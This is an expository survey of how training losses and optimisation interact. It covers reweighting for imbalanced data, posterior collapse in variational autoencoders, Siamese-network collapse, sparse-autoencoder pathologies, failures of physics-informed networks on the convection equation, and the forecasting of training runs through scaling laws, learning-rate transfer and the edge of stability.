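where π is the rare class's share of the data, r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight, and δ is the number of parameters per example. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the formula gives 7 instead of the usual 4. Once δ reaches 2π, here 0.4, no weight makes the two classes' error rates equal. In tests on photographs, the best weight also grew as the number of examples fell.

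These remedies are hard to apply in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on small, heavily unbalanced image datasets. Many of the methods require a group label for each example, and labelling by hand is often infeasible. The validation sets also contained too few examples from rare groups to be reliable for choosing settings, which would include the penalty strength and the stopping time.

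Weights that affect the trained model may still fail to produce what the designer wanted. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which 7% to 14% of people had the condition to be predicted. Reweighting narrowed the gap between two groups' rates of missed cases. When the group with the higher prevalence was a minority, about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in that group, roughly 82 more per 10,000 of its members. Overall accuracy barely changed. If the aim was to miss fewer cases in one group without missing more in the other, the weighted loss was misspecified.

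### Variational autoencoders that ignore their code

A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. For an input x, the encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes z. The decoder takes a code drawn from this distribution and assigns a probability p(x|z) to the input. Training minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

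The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes is from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The negative of the whole loss, called the ELBO, is a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the data.

Researchers hope that the code will capture the main ways the data vary. Often, the encoder instead outputs the prior for some of the code's numbers, whatever the input, and the decoder learns to ignore them. This is called posterior collapse.

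Most researchers blamed the KL term, because it is lowest when the code contains no information about the input. A common remedy is to raise the term's weight from zero to one during training. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found in *Don't Blame the ELBO!* that the code typically collapses again once the weight reaches one. If training with the full loss destroys an informative code that it had already found, a bad start can't be the only explanation.

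He and colleagues, as summarised by Lucas and colleagues, attributed collapse to the training dynamics. They suggested that early in training, the decoder keeps changing and the encoder lags behind the true posterior, which is the ideal distribution of codes for each input under a given decoder.

Lucas and colleagues found a third cause of collapse by studying linear autoencoders, for which they could calculate the optimum exactly. The cause in these models is σ², the amount of random noise that the decoder assumes in the data. They proved that the ELBO has the same global optimum as the exact log probability of the data and no additional local optima, so the KL term doesn't cause collapse in the linear case. Collapse also doesn't require a lagging encoder, because it can occur when the encoder matches the true posterior perfectly.

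Suppose the data vary in ten directions, with a variance of 5 in the first, 2 in the second and 0.1 in each of the others, and the code has two numbers. At the optimum, the decoder's squared weight for a direction is that direction's variance minus σ², or zero if the difference is negative. If σ² is fixed at 3, the first direction gets a squared weight of 2 and the second gets zero. One of the two numbers collapses even at the global optimum, because the model treats the variance in the second direction as noise. The loss is misspecified, so a better optimiser would not prevent the collapse.

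The result changes if training also adjusts σ². With only the first direction in the code, the best value of σ² is the average of the other nine variances, about 0.31. This is well below the second direction's variance of 2, so increasing the decoder's weight for that direction from zero lowers the loss. The collapsed solution is now a saddle point, which gradient descent can usually leave.

Lucas and colleagues report evidence that the assumed noise matters in a similar way in deep autoencoders with Gaussian decoders. They also cite a result by Alemi and colleagues that, with unlimited capacity, models with the same ELBO can have anything from an informative code to a collapsed one. In that case, the outcome depends on which of these solutions training reaches. Posterior collapse can therefore have several causes, and the presence of a KL term in the loss isn't enough to tell which one applies.

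### Siamese networks and the constant output

Siamese networks learn from unlabelled images. A program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and passes both through the same network. The loss is lower when the two outputs are more alike. Researchers hope the network will learn to represent what the image shows, since the alterations leave that unchanged. But a network that gives the same output for every image achieves the lowest possible loss and represents nothing about the images.

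Chen and He's SimSiam, which they introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), has a loss of this kind. Let z₁ and z₂ be the network's outputs for the two copies, and let p₁ and p₂ be the results of passing those outputs through a small extra network, the predictor. The loss is

L = ½D(p₁, sg(z₂)) + ½D(p₂, sg(z₁)),

where D is the negative cosine similarity, which reaches its minimum of −1 when two outputs point in the same direction. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient. It leaves the value of the loss unchanged, but the computer treats the enclosed output as a fixed target when it calculates the slopes.

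Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and kept everything else the same. The loss quickly reached −1, the outputs became constant, and ImageNet accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing. With the stop-gradient, the outputs stayed spread out and accuracy rose steadily.

Ordinary gradient descent therefore collapses to a constant output, as the loss predicts. SimSiam avoids this because its updates are not the gradient of the loss as written. The constant output still has the lowest loss, but the modified updates don't lead to it. Chen and He concluded that the method must in effect be solving a different optimisation problem.

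*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains why the predictor is also necessary. Without it, p₁ equals z₁ and p₂ equals z₂, so the first half of the loss contributes the gradient with respect to z₁ and the second half the gradient with respect to z₂. Together these make up half of the gradient without stop-gradients. The stop-gradients therefore change only the gradient's size, not its direction, and the network collapses.

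*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small network that learned representations of handwritten digits and their labels. With ordinary training, the representations of different labels eventually merged. With a stop-gradient, early learning was similar and training accuracy settled at a high level, but the label representations stayed apart. The training loss also stayed higher than in ordinary training, so choosing the run with the lower loss would have meant choosing the collapsed one.

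*LeJEPA* (2025) changes the loss instead of the updates. It adds a term that is low only if the outputs for a batch of images are spread out like a Gaussian cloud, with the same variance in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so it no longer minimises the loss, and the method doesn't need a stop-gradient. With networks of 0.3 and 0.6 billion parameters, a linear classifier trained on the outputs reached 77.1% and 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The paper also reports a smooth, stable loss curve for a network with 1.8 billion parameters. LeJEPA did better on other image tasks than I-JEPA, an earlier method, with a smaller network and a shorter training run. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new term. But the results show that gradient descent can learn useful representations from a Siamese loss when a constant output is no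 longer a perfect solution.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what a neural network represents internally. A sparse autoencoder takes the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and rewrites them as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a recognisable feature of the input, such as "this word is a date". With x for the activations, dᵢ for the directions and fᵢ ≥ 0 for the strength of each, the standard loss is

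‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero.

The penalty also makes the active strengths too small. Suppose x consists of a single feature of strength 1, and one direction matches it exactly. The loss is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.19 at f = 0.9 and 0.20 at the correct strength of 1. This *shrinkage* occurs at the global minimum, so it comes from the loss.

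*Feature absorption* is also a consequence of the sparsity penalty. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a unit that responds to numbers stops responding to dates once another unit specialises in dates. Suppose a date's activations are n + d, where n is a direction for numbers and d is a direction for dates, both of length 1 and at right angles. If both units are active with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single unit that points along n + d can reconstruct the activations equally well with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower if the number unit stays inactive on dates. A researcher who treats the number unit as a detector of numbers would miss every date. Better optimisation would make absorption more likely, since the model that researchers want has the higher loss.

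Dead units, which never or almost never become active, have a different cause. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, they can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned sparse autoencoder. Using them would usually improve the reconstruction, but a unit that never becomes active gets no gradient, like the inactive ReLU units in the proofs by Do and colleagues.

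How many units are dead at the start of training depends heavily on the data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on different models and found almost no dead units for GPT-2 but more than 70% for the protein model AlphaFold3. They traced the difference to dimensions of the activations whose average is large compared with their variation. Suppose one dimension averages 10 and every dimension varies by about 1. A unit whose weight vector has length 1 and a value of −0.5 in this dimension starts with an input of about −5, plus or minus 1, so it almost never becomes active. The ratio of average to variation can be measured before training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, it predicted the initial share of dead units, with rank correlations of 0.82 and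 0.89 for two kinds of dead unit. Units can recover if the autoencoder's bias learns to subtract the average, but this takes far too long when the ratio is high.

Engineers can reduce the number of dead units by reinitialising them using examples with large reconstruction errors, increasing the sparsity penalty gradually, or adding an auxiliary loss that revives them. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead restricts the parameter settings allowed during training. Standard autoencoders with about 4,000 units had roughly 20% dead units, and the restriction reduced this to almost none on two language models. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions also harmed the models' predictions less than it did with standard autoencoders, which supports the view that ordinary training failed to reach better solutions that existed.

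Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that gated autoencoders reduce shrinkage by computing separately whether a unit is active and how strongly. Methods that keep only the strongest units active produce more dead units and still depend heavily on auxiliary losses. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that general features keep their own units and absorption becomes less likely. On artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), they had especially many dead units when only about 15 units could be active at a time, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. The dead units still fired occasionally, and the paper suggests that training had settled in poor local minima. An auxiliary loss adapted to the nested dictionaries left fewer dead units and produced a better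 autoencoder.

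## Neural networks trained to solve equations: one failure, three diagnoses

An engineer can turn a differential equation into a loss without training labels. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position x and a time t and outputs an estimate of the solution, u(x, t). The training program calculates how fast this output changes with x and t and puts those rates into the equation. The residual is the difference between the equation's two sides. The loss is the average squared residual at a set of sampled points, plus the squared errors in the starting values and at the edges of the region.

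Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) fail on one of the simplest equations in physics, even though their loss looks ideal. The exact solution makes every term of the loss zero. Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the failure since 2021.

### A wave that goes flat

The convection equation, u_t + βu_x = 0, describes a shape that moves at speed β without changing. Here u_t and u_x are the rates of change of u in time and position. In the standard test, x runs from 0 to 2π, t runs from 0 to 1, and the starting shape is sin x. The two ends must always agree, as if the interval were a circle. The solution is sin(x − βt), because its u_t is −β cos(x − βt) and its βu_x is β cos(x − βt), which cancel. No other smooth function meets all the conditions. With "mean" standing for an average over sampled points, the loss is

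L = mean (u_t + βu_x)² + mean (u(x, 0) − sin x)² + mean (u(0, t) − u(2π, t))².

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained a network with four layers of 50 units on this loss. The network did well at low speeds, but its error reached almost 100% above β = 10. It typically failed by reproducing the starting wave and then going flat at zero.

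Any constant output satisfies the equation because its rates of change are zero. Its values at the two ends also match, as required, so it violates only the starting condition. If a network matches the starting wave and later goes flat, only the transition adds to the loss, and there are at least two ways to keep that loss small.

One way for a wrong function to reach zero sampled loss is to place its transition between sampled points. Take u = g(t) sin(x − βt), where g falls from 1 to 0, switching off the wave. The residual is g′(t) sin(x − βt), which is zero wherever g is level. On a grid of 101 positions and 101 times, g can fall entirely within the gap of 0.01 between two sampled times. The sampled loss is then exactly zero, while the average squared residual over the whole region is at least 50. A finer grid still allows such functions, but their drop must be steeper.

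The other way is to let the wave fade at the ends. At β = 50, the starting wave leaves the interval after 2π/50, or about 0.126 units of time, and the exact solution brings it back in at the other end. Suppose that it comes back with four fifths of its original height, then three fifths, and so on until nothing returns. The equation holds everywhere, and the only cost is a small mismatch between the ends during five crossings. The table compares these functions at β = 50:

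| Function | Loss on the 101 × 101 grid | Loss over the whole region | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Zero everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Wave switched off between the first two sampled times | 0 | at least 50 | about 100% |
| Wave that fades over five crossings | 0.013 | 0.013 | 69% |

Unlike the loss on the grid, the loss over the whole region is well specified in the strict sense. Both losses are higher for the faded wave than for the exact solution, so a network that ends training with the faded wave has minimised neither.

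### A landscape that traps or slows the optimiser

Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed the loss landscape. When they plotted the loss around their trained networks, the surface was smooth at β = 1 and became more irregular as β increased. They concluded that the optimiser had got stuck in a local minimum with a very high loss. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) also reports that the landscape becomes more complicated as β rises.

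The network was large enough for the task. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues started training at a low speed β and raised it in stages, the error fell from 90% to 2% at β = 30 and from 96% to 5% at β = 40. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) describes a similar check on a related equation. A network learned the exact solution when its training data included the correct values, but the same network failed when the loss used the equation instead of those values.

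These experiments rule out a lack of capacity, but they don't show that a barrier separates the failed network from the solution. In *Challenges in Training PINNs*, Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024) put more emphasis on slow training. They found that the residual term makes the loss very steep in a few directions and almost flat in many others, which slows gradient descent, as in the convex example among the proofs.

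Their remedy was a better optimiser. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature and takes longer steps where the surface is flat. At β = 40, the best run with Adam reached a loss of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and an error of 6%, while Adam followed by L-BFGS reached 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.4%. L-BFGS then stopped because its search for a step length failed, although the gradient was still large enough to allow progress. A third optimiser, which Rathore and colleagues designed, continued from there and cut the loss to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and the error to 0.2%. These are the best results over many settings, so they show that training can reach the solution but not how often it does.

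Rathore and colleagues also saw some runs with a loss near zero and an error near 100%. The two they plotted, one of them for convection, matched the starting values, were close to zero almost everywhere else, and were wrong at the ends of the interval.

### Too few digits

Neural network training software usually stores numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. *Physics-informed neural network applied to surface-tension-driven liquid film flows* (2021) reports that training failed at this precision and attributes the failure to digits lost while the optimiser searched for a step length. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that low precision is the general explanation for such failures. The standard L-BFGS program stops when the change from one step to the next falls below 10⁻⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between 1 and the next larger number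 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so rounding can make the program stop while the network could still improve. Rounding also halted learning in the grokking experiments, but through a different mechanism.

They trained networks from 2,000 random starting points in 32-bit arithmetic, and every one failed on the convection equation. They then took a failed network on which L-BFGS had stopped, switched to 64-bit arithmetic and trained it for another 2,000 iterations. The loss fell a little further without first rising, and the error dropped steeply.

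In fresh runs at β = 50 on 10,201 points, 32-bit arithmetic gave an average error of 69% and a loss of 0.0133, while 64-bit arithmetic gave an average error of 0.6% and a loss of 0.000005. The failed runs therefore ended far above the lowest loss the same network could reach, which makes them optimisation failures even on the sampled loss. Successful runs also passed through a stage with a low loss and a large error before they found the solution.

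The 2,000 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a good region that is extremely hard to find would produce the same result. Continuing the failed run with more digits is a much better test, because the extra digits would not have helped if a barrier had surrounded the failed network.

The faded wave may explain the missing barrier. Its loss depends on how much the wave's height drops at each crossing, and restoring the height gradually lowers the loss to zero. Its loss of 0.013 and error of 69% are very close to those of the 32-bit runs. This doesn't prove that those networks contained a fading wave, but it shows that such scores are possible without a hidden jump.

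He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, checked the precision remedy with five matched seeds. These are the relative errors of the plain network at β = 50:

| Seed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.005 | 0.896 | 0.806 | 0.914 | 0.800 |
| 64-bit | 0.080 | 0.738 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.052 |

They counted a run as successful if its error was below 0.05. By that measure, 64-bit arithmetic raised the number of successes only from zero to one, although four of the five errors fell by a factor of more than ten. Seed 1 still failed badly, which contradicts the claim that 64-bit arithmetic is all you need. In separate runs, a stricter stopping test lowered the median error but took much longer and didn't change the number of successes.

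### Fitting the points instead of the equation

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, proposed that the network satisfies the equation at the sampled points and violates it in between. They measured the loss at 10,000 fresh random points as well as at the training points. In failed runs, the training loss fell while the loss at fresh points stayed large. When they plotted the residual against time, it dipped at the sampled times and was large between them.

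Low precision does not fully explain the failure. Andersen and Matsubara found that 64-bit training also failed on the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string, when they used a grid of 144 points. Xu and colleagues had succeeded on the same equation with 10,201 points. When Andersen and Matsubara added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each sampled point, training succeeded with 144 points.

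The steepness penalty also made 32-bit training succeed on convection at β = 50, after a little over 5,000 iterations. A standard penalty on large weights worked too, but more slowly. With 64-bit arithmetic and the steepness penalty, the error on convection was 0.0005% using 800 points in total, compared with 0.6% for Xu and colleagues using about 10,400.

This diagnosis already had theoretical support. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, used two examples to prove that the sampled loss can approach zero while the loss over the whole region grows without limit. The networks in their examples become ever steeper, like the wave that switches off between two sampled times. They also proved that a suitable, slowly vanishing penalty on the weights prevents this. Their results concern networks that minimise the sampled loss, regardless of how they are found, so they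 don't establish that gradient descent ends at the bad ones.

Andersen and Matsubara go further and claim that the failed network reached a global minimum, but their own numbers don't support this. They put the failed run's training loss at about 0.1, whereas the exact solution has a loss of zero and a network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of only 0.5. The network had evidently overfitted, but it had not fully minimised even the sampled loss.

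The comparison between 144 and 10,201 points also has a weakness, because the two studies used different networks and software. The run with the added penalty is a cleaner comparison, but the penalty changes the loss landscape as well as the set of good solutions, and training was faster with it. A fix that works doesn't show what caused the failure, and the same objection applies to training in stages and to 64-bit arithmetic.

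He and Yuan tested another remedy that changes the loss. Their architecture processes short sequences of time steps, so it makes several predictions for the same point, and they added a term that penalises disagreement between those predictions. They argue that infinitely many wrong functions satisfy the equation at the sampled points and that the extra term excludes many of them. Without the term, the architecture failed on all five seeds at β = 50, in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. With it, two seeds succeeded in 32-bit and three in 64-bit, so the term and 64-bit arithmetic together were still not reliable. One of the 64-bit failures had an error of 129%.

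### Which tests separate the diagnoses

Three of the experiments discriminate fairly well, because the diagnoses predict different results:

| Experiment | Trapped in a local minimum | Too little precision | Overfitting at a global minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a failed convection run in 64-bit, 10,201 points | Stays stuck | Recovers | Stays stuck | Recovered |
| Train on the wave equation in 64-bit, 144 points | Could fail | Succeeds | Fails | Failed |
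| Train on convection in 32-bit with a steepness penalty, 400 interior points | No clear prediction | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeded |

No column matches all three results. Most plausibly, the studies examined different failures that look alike. With 10,201 points, the sampled loss was a fairly good guide to the solution, and the optimiser stopped too early. With 144 or 400 points, many more wrong functions could have a low sampled loss. If the 400 points formed a square grid, it had only about 2.4 time points per period of the exact wave, compared with almost 13 on the 10,201-point grid.

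Andersen and Matsubara accept that some failures come from optimisation. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solutions have sharp boundaries between regions, the training loss and the loss at fresh points stalled together in 32-bit arithmetic, and 64-bit arithmetic largely solved the problem. The dispute is therefore mainly about convection and similar equations, and about which cause dominates at a given number of points. Varying the precision, the number of points and the penalty together in a single network would help to settle it.

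The written formula is the same whatever points and precision the engineer chooses, so the formula alone doesn't determine which diagnosis is right. Someone thinking of the loss over the whole region would see that the network didn't minimise it and call this an optimisation failure. But if the network reached the lowest sampled loss, the optimiser worked, and the failure comes from the difference between the loss the designer intended and the one the computer calculated. A different optimiser would then either not help or find a hidden jump more efficiently.

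This gap is easy to overlook. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a teaching text, still attributes PINN failures mostly to optimisation, though it warns that a small total loss can hide large residuals in parts of the region. These are easy to check for without knowing the solution, because the correct residual is zero at every point. Yet Andersen and Matsubara write that they had not seen a direct comparison of training loss and test loss in earlier work on PINNs.

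## How well training runs have been forecast

Developers planning a large training run may want to forecast the loss it will reach, whether it will stay stable, which abilities the model will have, and how the model will behave in situations unlike its training data. Forecasts of the loss are often very accurate, and accuracy declines in the order listed.

### From small runs to a large one

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of several small training runs and extend to a larger one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the simplest version. If C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, the forecast is

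L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, A sets how far above L∞ the curve starts, and α sets how fast the curve falls. Researchers estimate all three from the pilot runs because the formula for the loss doesn't give their values. A theoretical account summarised by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, attributes the power-law shape to the data, which varies along many directions, by steadily smaller amounts from one direction to the next.

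OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's performance from models that used about 0.1% of its compute. It published the forecast after the run, so outsiders could not check it in advance. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since registered forecasts before its runs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, one forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, and the pilot runs used 300 times less compute than the full run. A single recipe set each model's configuration based on its compute budget.

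Marin's later "Hero Run" has 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. On 25 August 2026, Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, froze a forecast of the rest of that run. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose model that predicts missing entries in tables, and gave it the records of four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the Hero Run. A month later they compared the forecast with the next 14 measurements:

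| Forecast | Training records it used | Average error in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's scaling law | four smaller runs | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN | four smaller runs | 0.0788 |
| TabPFN | four smaller runs and the start of the Hero Run | 0.0216 |

TabPFN forecast less accurately than the scaling law until it was given data from the start of the run. The comparison covers only the first 14.61% of training, and Li and Liu finalized the scoring rules after two of the measurements had arrived.

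Pilot runs help forecast larger runs only if engineers tune them well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried many hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they used the best of 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With the best of 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with the best of 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

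The forecast also becomes less certain further from the pilot runs. If the curve passes exactly through the largest pilot run, an error of 0.01 in α changes the predicted distance from the floor by about 2% at ten times the compute and 6% at 300 times. The forecast also depends on how the floor is estimated. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the signals between layers. One of them, pre-norm, did better at the sizes tested. When they estimated a separate floor for each design, the other appeared to overtake pre-norm at larger sizes, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), which estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws, found that forecasts were generally most accurate when they came from models similar in size to the one being forecast.

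Forecasts need to account for the training data as well as model size. Li and Liu forecast the loss curves of larger models trained on 25 different data mixtures, using records from smaller models trained on the same mixtures. The average error was 0.013, but it rose to 0.103 when they removed the label that identified the mixture.

### Carrying the learning rate to a larger model

Trying many learning rates on a very large model is too expensive, so engineers search on a small model and convert the result. They have to convert it because the same learning rate has a larger effect on a wider network. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so the sum computed by a unit with n inputs can change by up to about nη in one step, a limit that doubles when the width doubles.

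*Maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, specifies how each layer's initial weights and learning rate should change with width. With Adam, the usual rule divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width grows. For one version of Muon, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) divides it by the square root of that factor. If the width grows from 512 to 8,192, the first rule divides the learning rate by 16 and the second by 4. The right learning rate therefore depends on the optimiser and the architecture, even though the loss stays the same.

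The method works well enough to save a lot of compute. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that its inventors carried settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, and that the search used only 7% of the compute for pre-training the large model. They had observed that the best settings stabilise as width grows, but could only conjecture why. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) later supplied a proof.

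Larger runs differ in more than width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that longer runs need a smaller peak learning rate even under μP, and adds a cube-root rule by which a run eight times as long would use half the peak rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust the weight decay. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate chosen on a small image model was apparently too large for a much deeper one, which fitted its training data poorly. The paper attributes this to the extra depth, but the larger model was also trained on a different dataset, and μP's inventors had warned that settings may not transfer between datasets.

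### The edge of stability

The learning rate also determines where gradient descent becomes unstable. The sharpness S is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the loss along that direction is ½Sx², with x measured from the minimum, one step of gradient descent turns x into (1 − ηS)x. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the run jumps from side to side of the minimum but settles. With a sharpness of 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps the run is 117 times as far from the minimum. The threshold is S = 2/η, here 200, the same limit that determined where the two-parameter network could settle.

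On a simple bowl-shaped loss, a run diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how neural networks usually avoid this. The sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The run then oscillates with growing swings, and the loss goes up. But the sharpness soon falls below 2/η again, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle repeats while the loss falls in the long run. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*.

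The explanation comes from the gradient during the oscillation. Let w be the midpoint, u the direction of the oscillation and x the current distance from the midpoint. The gradient at w + xu is approximately

∇L(w) + xS·u + ½x²∇S(w).

The first part is the ordinary gradient, and the second drives the oscillation. The third is the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also moves the network towards lower sharpness. This effect grows with x², so large oscillations lower the sharpness until they die down.

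Cohen and colleagues then averaged over the oscillation. The second part cancels because x keeps changing sign, which leaves a smooth path they call the *central flow*:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². At the edge of stability, only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so they could calculate it instead of measuring it:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows, which model an optimizer's time-averaged path, on six architectures, using small image and sorting tasks. The flows generally stayed close to the actual runs and matched the networks' predictions. Ordinary gradient flow departed from the runs once the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, reached the threshold where gradient descent becomes unstable.

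The theory's predictions were less accurate at high learning rates and in networks with ReLUs, and often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. The theory covers training on the full data without momentum, which is simpler than standard practice. Its derivation was heuristic, though *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the same flow more systematically for losses of a particular form.

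Central flows come closest to a forecast from the loss, because they treat the loss as a black box and need no separate description of the network. But they use the whole loss landscape, which already depends on the architecture and the data, and they also need the learning rate and the starting weights. They take far more computation than the training they describe, so they are useful for understanding optimisers rather than for planning runs.

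*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained one network with many optimisers and learning rates. Before the edge of stability, loss and sharpness followed very similar paths across runs, and the choice of optimiser mattered only near and at the edge. Two runs can have the same loss and sharpness and still produce different models, so this result is consistent with the optimiser comparisons by Singh and others.

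### Which runs will fail

Central flows don't forecast every divergence. At very high learning rates, some of Cohen and colleagues' runs suddenly diverged in the middle of training, but the calculated flow never did.

Seeing the start of a run doesn't reliably reveal a later failure either. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the settings, the code and the first 20% of each curve. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62, so their errors were a little over a third as large as those from repeating the last value. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably distinguished runs that later failed from healthy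 ones.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) reports much better results for small image classifiers. After five passes through the data, its predictor gave a failing run a higher risk score than a healthy one more than 99% of the time. The predictor had learned from earlier runs of the same kind, in effect a very large set of pilot runs.

Pilot runs can also be misleading. When Marin trained a language model with 32 billion parameters, the loss spiked far more often than in its earlier 8-billion run or 70-billion trials. Marin solved the problem without changing the loss function, by adding QK norm, an architectural change that rescales the vectors that attention heads compare.

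### Abilities that algebra can predict

In one artificial setting, researchers could predict almost perfectly what a network would learn. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) used modular arithmetic, the standard subject of grokking experiments. The tasks were to compute a result modulo 97 from two numbers a and b, such as a + b or 2a + b. The network represents a and b as points ωᵃ and ωᵇ on a circle in the complex plane, so multiplying the points adds the numbers. Its hidden units raise a weighted sum of the two inputs to a fixed power k.

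With k = 2, a hidden unit computes

(w₁ωᵃ + w₂ωᵇ)² = w₁²ω²ᵃ + 2w₁w₂ωᵃ⁺ᵇ + w₂²ω²ᵇ.

With k = 2, the only available terms correspond to 2a, a + b and 2b, however many units the network has. It can therefore learn a + b but not 2a + b, which needs k = 3. For the small positive or zero values of m and n in the experiment, the network can compute ma + nb if and only if m + n = k. It cannot compute ab or sums involving squares at any value of k tested.

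Kam and colleagues trained 585 networks, one for each combination of 39 tasks, five values of k and three seeds, and the algebra correctly predicted 584 of the outcomes. All 510 runs predicted to fail did fail, and 74 of the 75 predicted to succeed did succeed. The exception was one seed of a + 5b with k = 6. That task succeeded at all three seeds when the researchers trained the networks for longer and limited the size of the gradients.

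The 99.8% figure is less impressive than it sounds as a forecast of training. Always predicting failure would have been correct 87% of the time. The 510 failures test only whether the network can represent the answer, so gradient descent could have surprised the researchers only in the other 75 runs. Kam and colleagues say they haven't solved the optimisation dynamics. The networks also never grokked. They either learned the whole task almost at once or failed even on the training examples.

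All 585 runs used the same squared-error formula, so the loss function alone could not have been used to predict which ones would succeed. The forecast was based on the task, the activation function and the number encoding. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own encoding, it learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every k and failed only on ab.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

Large language models have no such algebra, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly because of how tests score them. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the chance of a complete answer rises from 0.1% to 11% and then 60%. A forecaster can avoid this jump by predicting the token probabilities first and then calculating the score from them. Marin's Delphi project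 uses a similar two-step calculation to forecast scores on tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic.

Reviewing the evidence in October 2026, Lourie and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen measures remove only part of the irregularity in how abilities change with scale. They report that some abilities emerge suddenly, others get worse with scale, and others first fall and then rise. They also cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Differences between random seeds add to the irregularity.

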